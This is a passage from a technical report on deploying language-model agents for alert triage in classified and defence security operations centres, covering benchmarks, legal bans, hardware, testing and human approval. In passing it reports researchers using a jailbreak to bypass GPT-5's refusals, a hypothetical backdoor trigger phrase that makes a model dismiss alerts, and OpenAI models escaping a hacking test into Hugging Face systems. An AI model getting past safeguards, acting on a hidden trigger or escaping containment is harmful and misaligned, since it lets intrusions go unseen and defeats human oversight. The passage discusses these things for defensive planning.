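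Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael was a party to the dispute and gave no measurements, and neither he nor the other officials at the conference mentioned alert triage. More detail may be slow to come, as experts in November were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor had (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

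A SOC that had built its agent on Claude would have had to replace the model within months and retest the agent. It is therefore worth designing the agent so that staff can swap the model, and keeping a second tested model ready.

Availability also depends on whether other programs can call the model through an API. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, had no API, and said, "I can't build agents." Yet the War Department had reported in May that users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. The official was probably referring to programs that call the model from outside, and the department to assistants that people set up inside the platform. Alert triage needs agents that can be called from outside, because the SIEM has to send them alerts automatically. The classified regions may differ, so a SOC should ask about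 an API before it asks which model is best.

New models can also arrive late. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

### Five open-weight models on the same alerts

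Tsegai and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for a SOC that wants to run its own model. They tested five open-weight models in the full version of AIDA, using the same 300 alerts as in their tests of AIDA with roles removed.

They scored the models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that really were attack-related. Recall is the share of attack-related alerts that the system escalated, so it equals one minus the miss rate. The formula is

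F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a precision of 0.868 and a recall of 0.611, which gives an F1 of 0.717. F1 combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and lies closer to the lower one.

In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The error counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

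| Model | Released | F1 | Attacks missed (of 54) | False escalations (of 246) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.098 | 49 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 0.656 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 | 0.717 | 21 | 5 |
| Gemma4 31B | 2026 | 0.777 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 0.952 | 4 | 1 |

Qwen3.5 9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the same number of errors of each type as GPT-4.1 on the same alerts. It is the second-smallest model in the table and outperformed a model more than thirteen times its size.

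Release date predicts the ranking better than size. Newer models have had more training in calling tools, following long instructions and replying in a fixed format, and AIDA depends on all three. Size does help among models of the same generation, as the two Llama models show. Parameter counts can also be misleading, because GPT-OSS 120B uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for any one token. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions during development with GPT-4.1 as their reference model, so another model might do better with instructions written for it.

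F1 counts a missed attack and a false escalation as equally bad, which is wrong for triage. Gemma4, from Google, missed no attack-related alerts but still scored well below Qwen because it escalated 31 of the 246 harmless ones. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, would get about 1,260 false escalations daily. Qwen escalated one harmless alert, which would mean about 40 a day, although one error is too few for a reliable estimate. GPT-OSS would produce few false escalations, but it missed 39% of the attack-related alerts.

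These alerts came from the same easy scenario as AIDA's main result. The ranking is a reason to shortlist Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, but the SOC should choose between them by testing both on its own alerts.

### Stronger and weaker models on SIABench

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) describe a second benchmark, SIABench, which they built with researchers from Canada's defence research agency. Its triage test has 135 alerts, 55 of them real attacks. With each alert, the agent received a recording of about 10,000 packets of network traffic. It examined the recording with command-line tools and then called the alert a true or false positive. This is easier than ALERT-BENCH, where the agent has to find the relevant records itself.

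| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | False alarms wrongly called real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, caught 85% of the attacks but also called more than two-fifths of the false alarms real, which would leave analysts with much of their original queue. A SOC that looked only at missed attacks might overlook this problem and think the model adequate. All four models are now more than a year old, but the gap between strong and weak models carries over to newer ones.

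The benchmark also includes 25 longer investigations, with questions about memory dumps, malware and network recordings. Here the larger Llama 3.1 models did better. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered on average 7%, 17% and 23% of the questions in each investigation. The smallest often repeated the same command until it ran out of turns. DeepSeek-Reasoner, the best open-weight model in the test, averaged 49%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 82%. A small model that can handle triage may therefore be of little use to second-tier analysts.

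GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on some of the material, so Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to complete the test. A SOC shouldn't depend on a jailbreak, because the next version of the model may block it. The SOC should ask the vendor for a version that accepts defensive work, and the agent's software should escalate any alert the model refuses to examine.

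### Rules on Chinese models

The best open-weight model in each benchmark is Chinese, and US law keeps such models out of defence networks. The main rule, section 1532 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). ETO, a Georgetown University observatory that tracks AI legislation, says the department had 30 days from enactment to remove covered systems. The ban also applies to contractors. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military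 activities that support functions such as counterterrorism.

Summaries of the law differ on how it applies to companies other than DeepSeek. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* separates AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer from a wider group of companies that appear on specific lists or are subject to foreign influence. Alibaba is on one such list. In July 2026, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) required contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, with one exception while a lawsuit is pending. A US defence SOC should therefore treat Alibaba's Qwen models as barred, even on an air-gapped network, unless the SOC has a waiver.

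Section 6604 of the same act sets a narrower rule for intelligence agencies, requiring guidelines for removing DeepSeek and its successors from their systems. Civilian agencies are subject to a Department of Homeland Security order. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) describes the order as a ban on DeepSeek technology, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that it also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek. The order dates from late July, but the department made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

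So a civilian agency may be allowed to run Qwen where a defence agency is not. Its lawyers should check, because the rules are tightening. Other governments set their own rules.

A model's name doesn't reliably show its origin, because anyone can tune an open-weight model, rename it and build it into a product. The law firm Freshfields advises that complying with section 1532 requires research into a model's origins and ownership. For a SOC, that means asking every supplier of an AI product, in writing, which original model the product was built from.

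### Should an agency run one offline where the law allows it?

The case for running DeepSeek inside the network is that an air gap removes the most obvious danger. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the US government justified its ban partly by pointing to servers in China and the risk that China could obtain sensitive data. A copy on an isolated server sends nothing to China. Model weights are a file of numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves. The agency can choose the software that runs them and restrict what that software can reach.

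The other argument for Chinese models is performance, and even their critics concede part of it. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. But those findings come from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which care about cost at huge scale. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day has a much smaller workload, so it can afford a larger American model.

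The case against Chinese models is that, as the House Homeland Security Committee warns, they can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An air gap does not protect against this. If a developer trained a model to call an alert harmless whenever a certain phrase appeared, an intruder could put the phrase in a file name and wait for it to reach the logs. Neither benchmark tested for such hidden behaviour. Models from other countries can have it too, so import checks matter whatever the model's origin.

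The committee also warns about dependence on Chinese models, comparing them to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is weaker for an offline SOC, because it can keep its copy of the model indefinitely and a model is easier to replace than telecoms equipment. The SOC may not be able to get future versions, however, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

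On balance, alert triage is a poor place to take this risk. The agent decides which alerts nobody else will look at, so one planted blind spot could hide an intrusion. On this test, Qwen made 30 fewer false escalations than Gemma4 but missed four more attacks. An agency could probably close much of the gap in false escalations by writing better instructions for Gemma4 or trying newer American models. It could still run Qwen in a separate laboratory for comparison, which the defence act's waivers for evaluation seem to allow.

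### How much hardware to buy

Two figures determine the hardware: how much memory the model needs and how many tokens it must process per second.

The memory a model needs depends mostly on how many parameters it has. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes 18 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop graphics card. A model with 31 billion takes 62 gigabytes and needs a data-centre card. Llama 3.1 405B would take 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte cards can hold. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces these figures, but sometimes lowers quality. The model also needs working memory for each alert in progress.

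In a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, an agent that used as many tokens per alert as AIDA did with GPT-4.1 (33,942 on average) would have to process about 339 million tokens a day, or an average of about 3,900 a second. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method in ALERT-BENCH, used 5,075 tokens per alert and would need about 590 a second, but it missed too many attacks to justify the lower token use. AIDA's investigator working alone used 6,737 tokens per alert and would need about 780 a second.

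Another model may use far more or fewer tokens than GPT-4.1, especially if it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The hardware needed also depends on the split between tokens read and tokens written, because reading is much faster than writing. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4.1, $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert implies that roughly a fifth of the tokens were written. At that ratio, the full load is about 3,100 tokens read and 800 written each second.

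Alerts do not arrive evenly, so the table assumes that the busiest hour brings four times the average number. It also assumes that fixed queries can safely close 80% of alerts before they reach the agent. A SOC should replace both assumptions with its own figures.

| Method | Alerts reaching the agent per day | Average tokens per second | Tokens per second to keep up in the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|---|
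| Full AIDA | 10,000 | 3,930 | 15,710 |
| Full AIDA, after filtering | 2,000 | 790 | 3,140 |
| Investigator alone | 10,000 | 780 | 3,120 |
| Investigator alone, after filtering | 2,000 | 160 | 620 |
| Direct-Prompt | 10,000 | 590 | 2,350 |

Suppose a server can sustain 2,000 tokens a second on this mix of input and output. Running full AIDA on every alert would then take two servers for the average load and eight for the busiest hour. Filtering alerts first would reduce the number needed for the busiest hour to two. But if the filter closes an alert about a real attack, that alert never reaches the agent, and the mistake counts towards the SOC's miss rate.

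The other way to avoid buying hardware for the peak is to let alerts queue. If the SOC buys enough capacity for twice the average load, the agent can handle about 833 alerts an hour. The busiest hour brings about 1,667, so 833 are still waiting when the hour ends, and the last of them waits an hour. The queue clears in a little under two hours. If the SOC accepts that delay, it needs four servers instead of eight. The SOC can reduce the risk by sorting the queue so that the alerts most likely to be attacks go first.

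An attack can itself cause the peak in alerts. In the test at the business software host, one simulated attack set off 1,866 alerts, which would occupy this agent for more than two hours. An intruder could also trigger harmless alerts on purpose to delay investigation of the important one. Grouping alerts from the same rule and machine within a short period, and investigating each group once, prevents most of that load. The agent should still check that the alerts in a group describe the same activity.

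Before ordering a server, the SOC should borrow one and measure its speed with the chosen model, the SOC's own alerts and several investigations running at once. A vendor's advertised speed may be based on short questions, while an agent reads long logs. An enclave also needs a spare server on site, because a replacement may take weeks to get through security checks. On a ship or in a small locked room, power or cooling may limit the hardware more than the budget does. A SOC in a cloud region buys no servers, but it should do the same calculation and get the busiest-hour figure guaranteed in its contract, since other users of the region may be busy at the same time.

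## Testing the agent before it may close alerts

A SOC should test an agent on its own network before letting it close alerts. A sensible test has four stages. First, the agent investigates old alerts from the SOC's records. Next, in shadow mode, it gives a verdict on every live alert. These verdicts have no effect, but software compares them with the analysts' verdicts. Then the agent starts to close alerts, and analysts review every closure. Finally, analysts review only a sample of the closures.

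### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

Public benchmarks can help a SOC decide which models to try, but the SOC can't use them to predict how often an agent will miss attacks on a classified network, which has its own detection rules and unusual but harmless activity.

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) tested older kinds of machine learning on 74,909 alerts that analysts at a working SOC had labelled. When applied to another organisation with a different SIEM, the trained models ranked threats worse than chance. A language model should handle unfamiliar field names better because it processes them as text, but it would still lack information about which scripts the new network's administrators run every night.

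The performance of even simple methods varies from network to network. When Uetz and colleagues sorted alerts by severity label, the score averaged 0.72 across their eight datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so on some networks the label was probably little better than chance.

The attacks differ too. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and ran a full detection system on it, with Google's Gemini 4 making the final triage decisions. The system found about 60% of the simulated attacks, but 17% of those whose types had not been used to tune it.

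A model's training data may also have included a public benchmark's answers. Jajodia and colleagues took the longer investigations in SIABench from exercises on public training sites, because organisations rarely share data on real incidents. Solutions to those exercises are online, so the researchers reworded the scenarios, removed company names and renamed files to make memorised answers less useful. Alerts from a classified network don't have this problem unless the SOC has tuned the model on them.

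### What a 3.1% miss rate means each day

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are attack-related. Suppose also that its agent performs exactly as AIDA did for Tsegai and colleagues, missing 7 of 225 attack-related alerts (3.1%) and escalating 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. Each day it would produce:

- missed attack-related alerts: 10 × 7/225 ≈ 0.31
- false escalations: 9,990 × 12/1,022 ≈ 117

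The agent would escalate about 127 alerts a day, of which about 10 would be real. It would miss one attack-related alert roughly every three days, or about 113 a year.

Direct-Prompt, the single-pass method, would miss about four a day. The table compares the two methods with an imaginary agent that closes every alert unread. The figure for Direct-Prompt's false escalations is rough because it is derived from published scores that imply only one such error in the benchmark.

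| Per day | AIDA | Direct-Prompt | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts missed | 0.31 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 117 | 10 | 0 |
| Share of alerts closed | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Share of verdicts correct | 98.82% | 99.86% | 99.90% |

The agent that reads nothing ranks first on both accuracy and closure rate, and AIDA ranks last, so a SOC that picks its agent by either measure will pick the wrong one.

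When attacks are rarer, a smaller share of the escalated alerts are also attack-related. In the benchmark, attacks made up 18% of all alerts, and 95% of the alerts AIDA escalated were attack-related. Here attacks make up 0.1% of alerts, so the figure falls to about 8% even though the agent is no worse. Managers should warn second-tier analysts about this, who may otherwise conclude that the agent is broken.

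One intrusion often sets off several alerts, so a SOC can miss an alert and still detect the intrusion. In three of Canale's simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack activity, but for every attack it handled, at least one other alert still reached an analyst. A SOC should therefore count missed alerts and missed intrusions separately.

### Why random checks of closed alerts find so little

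Having an analyst recheck a random sample of the agent's closed alerts works badly when attacks are rare. In the example, the agent closes about 9,873 alerts a day and gets an average of 0.31 of them wrong, or about one in 32,000. A team that reviewed 100 closures a day would take most of a year, on average, to find one wrong closure. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, where about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, it would take ten times as long.

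Finding no attacks in a random sample of closed alerts is also weak evidence that the agent missed few. If a share *p* of closures hides an attack, the chance that *n* random reviews all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean reviews, the SOC can be 95% confident only that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*.

If reviewers check 100 closures a day for a month and find no missed attacks, those 3,000 clean reviews show that fewer than about 0.1% of closures hide an attack. An agent that closed every alert would also be wrong in only 0.1% of its closures, so the month of checking barely rules out an agent that does no investigating. Showing that the rate is below one in 32,000 would take about 95,000 clean reviews.

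Reviewers would not catch every attack the agent misses. Begimher and colleagues report that second-tier analysts typically detect about 85–90% of attacks when they work under time pressure.

Random checks are still useful for finding closures based on poor evidence. The agent may have searched the wrong machine, or relied on a change record for a different date. Such faults are probably far more common than missed attacks, so a modest sample can measure them. If 300 random closures all rest on sound evidence, the rate of badly supported closures is probably below 1%.

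### What seeded attacks add

A seeded attack is a harmless simulated attack that the SOC runs on its own network to see whether the SIEM detects it and the agent escalates it. Because the SOC knows which alerts the seeded attacks caused, it can measure the agent's miss rate without searching thousands of closed alerts for mistakes. If the agent misses none of 100 seeded attacks, its miss rate is probably below 3%.

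That limit applies only to the types of attack in the test. If the 100 seeds cover ten attack types with ten seeds each, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any single type. AIDA, for example, missed 3.1% of attack-related alerts overall but all three alerts for service scanning. A SOC that worries most about stolen administrator accounts should use the most seeds for that type.

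Small tests can mislead. In three of Canale's two-day simulations, 25 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and none disappeared from the analysts' queue. In three new simulations, 4 of 23 such attacks did. The first result alone suggests only that the loss rate is below about 11%.

An agent with a true miss rate of 3.1% has only about a 4% chance of catching all 100 seeds. A SOC that requires a perfect score will therefore either reject a good agent or rerun the test until the agent passes by luck, which proves nothing. It is better to decide before testing how many misses to accept. One miss in 100 puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at about 4.7%. Four misses put it at about 8.9%, which is still below the 10–15% of attacks that second-tier analysts typically miss.

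Amazon's method for building SIR-Bench is a good model for making seeds. Begimher and colleagues started from 129 patterns in past incident records. Their software set up a cloud environment like the original and repeated the attacker's steps in order, from a machine in a separate account. A language model then wrote variations with different resource names, timing and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them as unrealistic or as leaving too little evidence. The team also created harmless cases that looked suspicious, such as legitimate administrative work that matched an attack pattern.

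Amazon's agent missed some attacks more often than others in the resulting 794 cases. It missed 1 of 135 password-guessing cases but 6 of 100 involving misconfigured systems.

On an air-gapped network, the SOC should base its seeded test incidents on its own past incidents and exercises. These seeds might include an unregistered USB drive, a login to an administrator's account from the wrong workstation, and a bulk copy of dummy files to a disk. Account and file names should not contain words like "test", because the agent could learn to recognise them. Someone outside the analyst team should hold the list of seeds, so that nobody mistakes one for a real intrusion and shuts down a server. If a seed sets off no alert, the SOC should record a failure of its detection rules, because the agent had nothing to investigate.

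### The four stages

The pass marks below are suggestions for a SOC with about 10,000 alerts a day, based on the arithmetic above.

| Stage | Start when | Measure | Pass mark | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past alerts | Two analysts have checked the answers, and the model and instructions are final | Misses by attack type, false escalations, failed searches | The agent escalates every known intrusion, and the second tier can handle the false escalations | Closures after failed searches, or different verdicts on the same alert |
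| Shadow mode | The agent has passed replay and nobody has changed it since | Seeded attacks missed by the agent and by analysts, disagreements, delay in the busiest hour | At most 4 misses in 100 seeds, and no more than the analysts | Several misses of one attack type, or a queue that keeps growing |
| Every closure reviewed | The agent has passed shadow mode for the chosen alert types | Closures that reviewers reverse, closures with poor evidence | For each alert type, 300 closures in a row with sound evidence | Any closed attack, or the same wrong explanation more than once |
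| Sampled review | The alert type has passed full review | Fresh seeds every month, random and targeted samples | The same marks, recalculated every quarter | Any closed attack, or a sudden change in the closure rate |

Replay can take the agent through months of past alerts in days, but it is easy to get wrong. The alerts should be newer than any that staff used while writing the agent's instructions. Ghifiardi and Rachman followed this rule by training on 270 days of alerts and testing on the next 90.

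The agent must not see anything recorded after the alert, either. In Elastic's own SOC, agents look up how analysts closed similar cases in the previous 30 days. In a replay, a lookup like that could return how analysts closed the alert being tested, unless the software hides later records.

The analysts' past verdicts also need checking. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the SIEM's category for an alert scored 0.995 out of 1 at predicting the analysts' verdict. The analysts may have been right to trust the category, but if they were copying it, an agent that copied it would also score highly. A second analyst should reinvestigate a sample of the alerts without seeing the category or the first verdict.

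Those 74,909 alerts also contained only 503 distinct combinations of the seven features the researchers used, so a large replay may test far fewer situations than its size suggests. Each alert should also go through the agent several times, because Canale found that Gemini 4 can give different verdicts on identical input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Shadow mode is the first test on live alerts, and it should last at least a month so that it covers software updates and month-end jobs. Elastic similarly ships its product with automatic closure turned off and suggests that customers start with notes and tags, then compare these with their analysts' decisions. But analysts who read the agent's note first may simply agree with it, so the software should hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has decided. A senior analyst should then settle each disagreement without knowing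 which verdict was the agent's.

An agent shouldn't pass the test on agreement with analysts alone. Elastic reported that, after a series of changes, agreement between its agents' verdicts and the analysts' reasons for closing cases rose from 60% to 92%. That is an improvement, but the figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. Seeded attacks show how many attacks the agent misses, and in shadow mode they also test the analysts, who are working through the same alerts. If the analysts miss 12 of 100 seeded attacks and the agent misses 4, the SOC has a much better argument for letting the agent close alerts than a benchmark could provide.

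In the third stage the agent closes alerts for real, and an analyst checks each closure on the same day. Nobody can review 9,873 closures a day, so the SOC should begin with one or two detection rules that together produce perhaps a few hundred alerts a day. The analyst should check the agent's reason for closing the alert as well as its verdict. Each further rule goes through the same stage before the agent may close that rule's alerts without a full review.

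Sampled review continues indefinitely. Part of the sample should be random, and part should target the riskiest closures, such as those that followed a failed search or came from a rule that rarely fires. With 25 new seeds a month, the SOC would have a fresh set of 100 every four months. If the agent closes a real attack, staff should return alerts of that type to full review until they understand why. A new model version also goes back to replay.

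### Scoring without a hosted judge

Software can measure the miss rate without AI by comparing the agent's verdicts with the known answers and counting the errors. Judging the quality of an investigation report is harder, and many test systems give that job to a second language model, called a judge. The judge is usually a commercial model reached over the internet, so this part of the test doesn't work behind an air gap.

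The test software and the tools for labelling examples may also stop working without an internet connection. A blog post on tianpan.co points out that test software often downloads its benchmark data while it runs, and that labelling tools are often online services. The post suggests blocking all outgoing connections to see what breaks, and says most teams find five to fifteen dependencies they didn't know about. It makes sense to do this on a connected network first, where repairs are easier.

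The SOC then needs a judge that runs locally, and it can't assume that the replacement will give the same scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading judge models at the research organisation RAND and found none reliable on every benchmark. Changing an answer's wording, length or even formatting could affect a judge's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares eight judges, including small open-weight ones that an enclave could run, and treats reliability as several properties to measure separately. These include accuracy against known answers, whether a judge's verdict changes when two answers swap places, and whether it favours longer answers.

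A SOC can calibrate its local judge before moving it across the air gap. Staff collect a few hundred reports on unclassified test alerts, then have analysts, the hosted judge and the local judge each score them. If the local judge disagrees with the analysts much more than the analysts disagree with each other, the SOC should choose another local judge. Once it has chosen one, it should keep that judge fixed, because a new judge can change the scores even if the agent hasn't changed. The judge should also be a different model from the agent, or it may miss the same evidence as the agent.

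A simpler tool sometimes works better than a language model for checking whether a report contains each expected finding. Begimher and colleagues tried a language model, but people often disagreed with its decisions. They switched to a formula that measures how much wording two texts share, which matched human judgements 91.3% of the time. The formula needs no model and gives the same answer every time.

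### What ECS Federal's 70% closure rate leaves out

The best-known figure from a government contractor comes from ECS Federal, which runs a round-the-clock SOC for many clients. In AFCEA's *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026), a collection of company submissions for a US defence technology conference, ECS reported that AI agents closed 70% of its first-tier alerts "safely without analyst involvement". Each analyst had previously handled more than 2,500 alerts a month. ECS said it had since expanded its operations by 20% without hiring. Maglin's *Advancing Security Operations Through Agentic AI*, the summary of a talk at the conference, gives the same figures.

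Dropzone AI, which supplied the agents, puts the volume at about 30,000 alerts a month in *How ECS Broke the SOC Scalability Ceiling with AI SOC Agents*, so a 70% closure rate means about 21,000 closures a month. If the figures are right, that saves a lot of work.

None of these accounts gives a miss rate or explains how ECS established that the closures were safe. If one alert in 1,000 were attack-related, as in the earlier example, there would be 30 a month. Agents that closed 70% of all alerts could close about one of these 30 at AIDA's miss rate, about 12 at Direct-Prompt's, or 21 if they chose alerts at random.

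Canale's experiments show how far the two measures can diverge. When Gemini 4 reviewed every alert, false alarms fell from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected were left with no alert. With a smaller Gemini model, 17 were left with none. Canale notes that a closure rate does not reveal these missed attacks.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, published by the security company Sophos (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), describes a system that closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts over six months, with a miss rate of 1.36%. AACT is not a language-model agent. It learns from analysts' past decisions, so an attack that the analysts would also have dismissed probably doesn't count as a miss. Even so, a reader can use these two figures to judge whether closing that many alerts justifies the misses, which is impossible with the ECS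 figure.

ECS may well have the missing numbers, because Dropzone AI says ECS tried the agents on real alerts and compared their work with human triage before buying. An agency considering the same product should ask for the trial results, including how many attack-related alerts the trial contained and how many of those the agents closed. The agency should still run its own test, because ECS's SOC serves clients across North America, and many of the alerts that are easy to close there may be failed attacks from the internet, which an isolated network rarely sees.

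## Which decisions the agent may take and which stay with people

An agent that passes its tests can start to close alerts. But a SOC also makes decisions that change the network or affect people, such as cutting off a computer, disabling an account or reporting an employee to the security office. Wrongly disconnecting a server in the middle of an operation does harm at once, whereas wrongly closing an alert often does not.

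There is no agreed standard for which of these decisions an agent may take. According to AFCEA, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the US military's network infrastructure, told companies ahead of a June 2026 conference that industry lacked mature standards for governing agents. A SOC therefore has to write its own rules, and the best place to start is the general advice published by governments.

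### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its broadest rule is that organisations should only use AI agents for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

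Taken literally, that advice would rule out using agents for alert triage on a classified network, because the logs are sensitive and a wrongly closed alert can hide an intruder for months. But the agencies also explain how people should approve an agent's high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. The guidance doesn't resolve this tension. A SOC that wants an agent to close alerts on a classified network should get a signed, written decision from the official who accepts security risks for that network, rather than simply label triage "low-risk".

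The agencies' more specific rules are easier to apply:

- System designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent does not.
- A person approves high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. The agencies' examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
- The system holds any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
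- The organisation rates each action the agent could take by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.
- An agent that is uncertain stops and escalates.

The most important rule is that the agent must not decide when it needs permission, because a single mistake could then remove the safeguard. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In a SOC, ordinary software outside the model should hold the list of permitted actions and refuse everything else. The agencies also have rules on agents' privileges and identities, which limit the damage if that list allows too much.

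The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It still encouraged defenders to adopt agents, which it said could become a "powerful force multiplier". It advised them to begin with lower-risk uses, require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, make sure people can review and reverse what agents do, and extend autonomy only as confidence grows. "Begin with" is less restrictive than the "only" of the May guidance, but the difference may be one of emphasis, since the May guidance also recommends increasing autonomy in steps.

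Australian agencies also have mandatory rules, in an addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI. A person must be accountable for an agent's decisions, even those it reaches by itself over several steps. Agencies must also keep a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop or reverse it. The standard calls for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions and for documented escalation paths. Because it accepts either form of oversight, an agency could let an agent isolate a workstation without asking first, provided that someone is watching and a named person is accountable for the result.

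### Five tests for each action

None of this tells a SOC what to do about a particular server at 3 a.m. Five questions cover most cases on an isolated network:

1. Can someone undo the action, and how quickly?
2. What mission depends on the system?
3. How much time is there before an attacker does more harm?
4. How strong is the evidence?
5. Who has the legal authority to decide?

Some actions are harder to undo than they look. Reconnecting an isolated workstation takes one command if the SOC can still reach it. But isolating a machine at a distant base may cut the link the SOC needs to reconnect it, and then someone at the base has to do it by hand. Restarting a machine erases whatever was in memory, which may include the only copy of the malware. Staff should practise reversing each action before an agent is allowed to take it.

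Logs don't show which mission a server supports. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on a small water utility, where whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the supply. A military SOC has the same problem, and the answer changes from day to day because a server that matters little one day may support an operation the next. The units that run operations should keep a list of the systems they depend on. The agent should be able to read the list but not edit it, and it should treat any machine missing from the inventory as a mission system.

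Time and evidence belong together, because waiting for better evidence gives an intruder longer to work. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is a real attack, *H* the extra harm an attacker would do while the agent waits for a person, and *C* the cost of interrupting the system for that time if the alert is false. Acting at once is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

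Suppose that isolating an office computer loses its user an hour of work, and that leaving an intruder alone for that hour would add 100 hours of cleanup. Isolation is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, about 8% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real, so by this calculation it would be worth isolating the machine behind every escalated alert. That would also interrupt up to 117 harmless machines a day, which no organisation would tolerate for long. Now suppose that the machine is a server and that interrupting it for an hour would lose the equivalent of 10,000 hours of work. The threshold rises to 99%, and few first investigations produce evidence that strong.

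The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the harm from a failed military operation in working hours. But the example shows how the same evidence can justify isolating one machine and not another. A SOC should estimate *p* from how often alerts with similar evidence turned out to be real. The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute. For example, AIDA's Strategist reported 95% confidence that a run of ordinary mail logins was an attack.

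Legal authority differs from the other four tests because strong evidence can't make up for a lack of it. Governments usually reserve certain decisions for particular officials, such as opening an inquiry into an employee or releasing data to another network. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises organisations to designate authorised users for "preapproved and tested containment actions", meaning actions that stop an intrusion from spreading. By users, CISA presumably means people, so a SOC that gives an agent the same permission goes beyond this advice and should get the system owner's written agreement.

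### The decision table

The table applies the five tests to four classes of decision. If the tests place an action in different columns, the rightmost of those columns applies.

| | Agent acts alone | Agent closes, people audit | Agent contains, person on the loop | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
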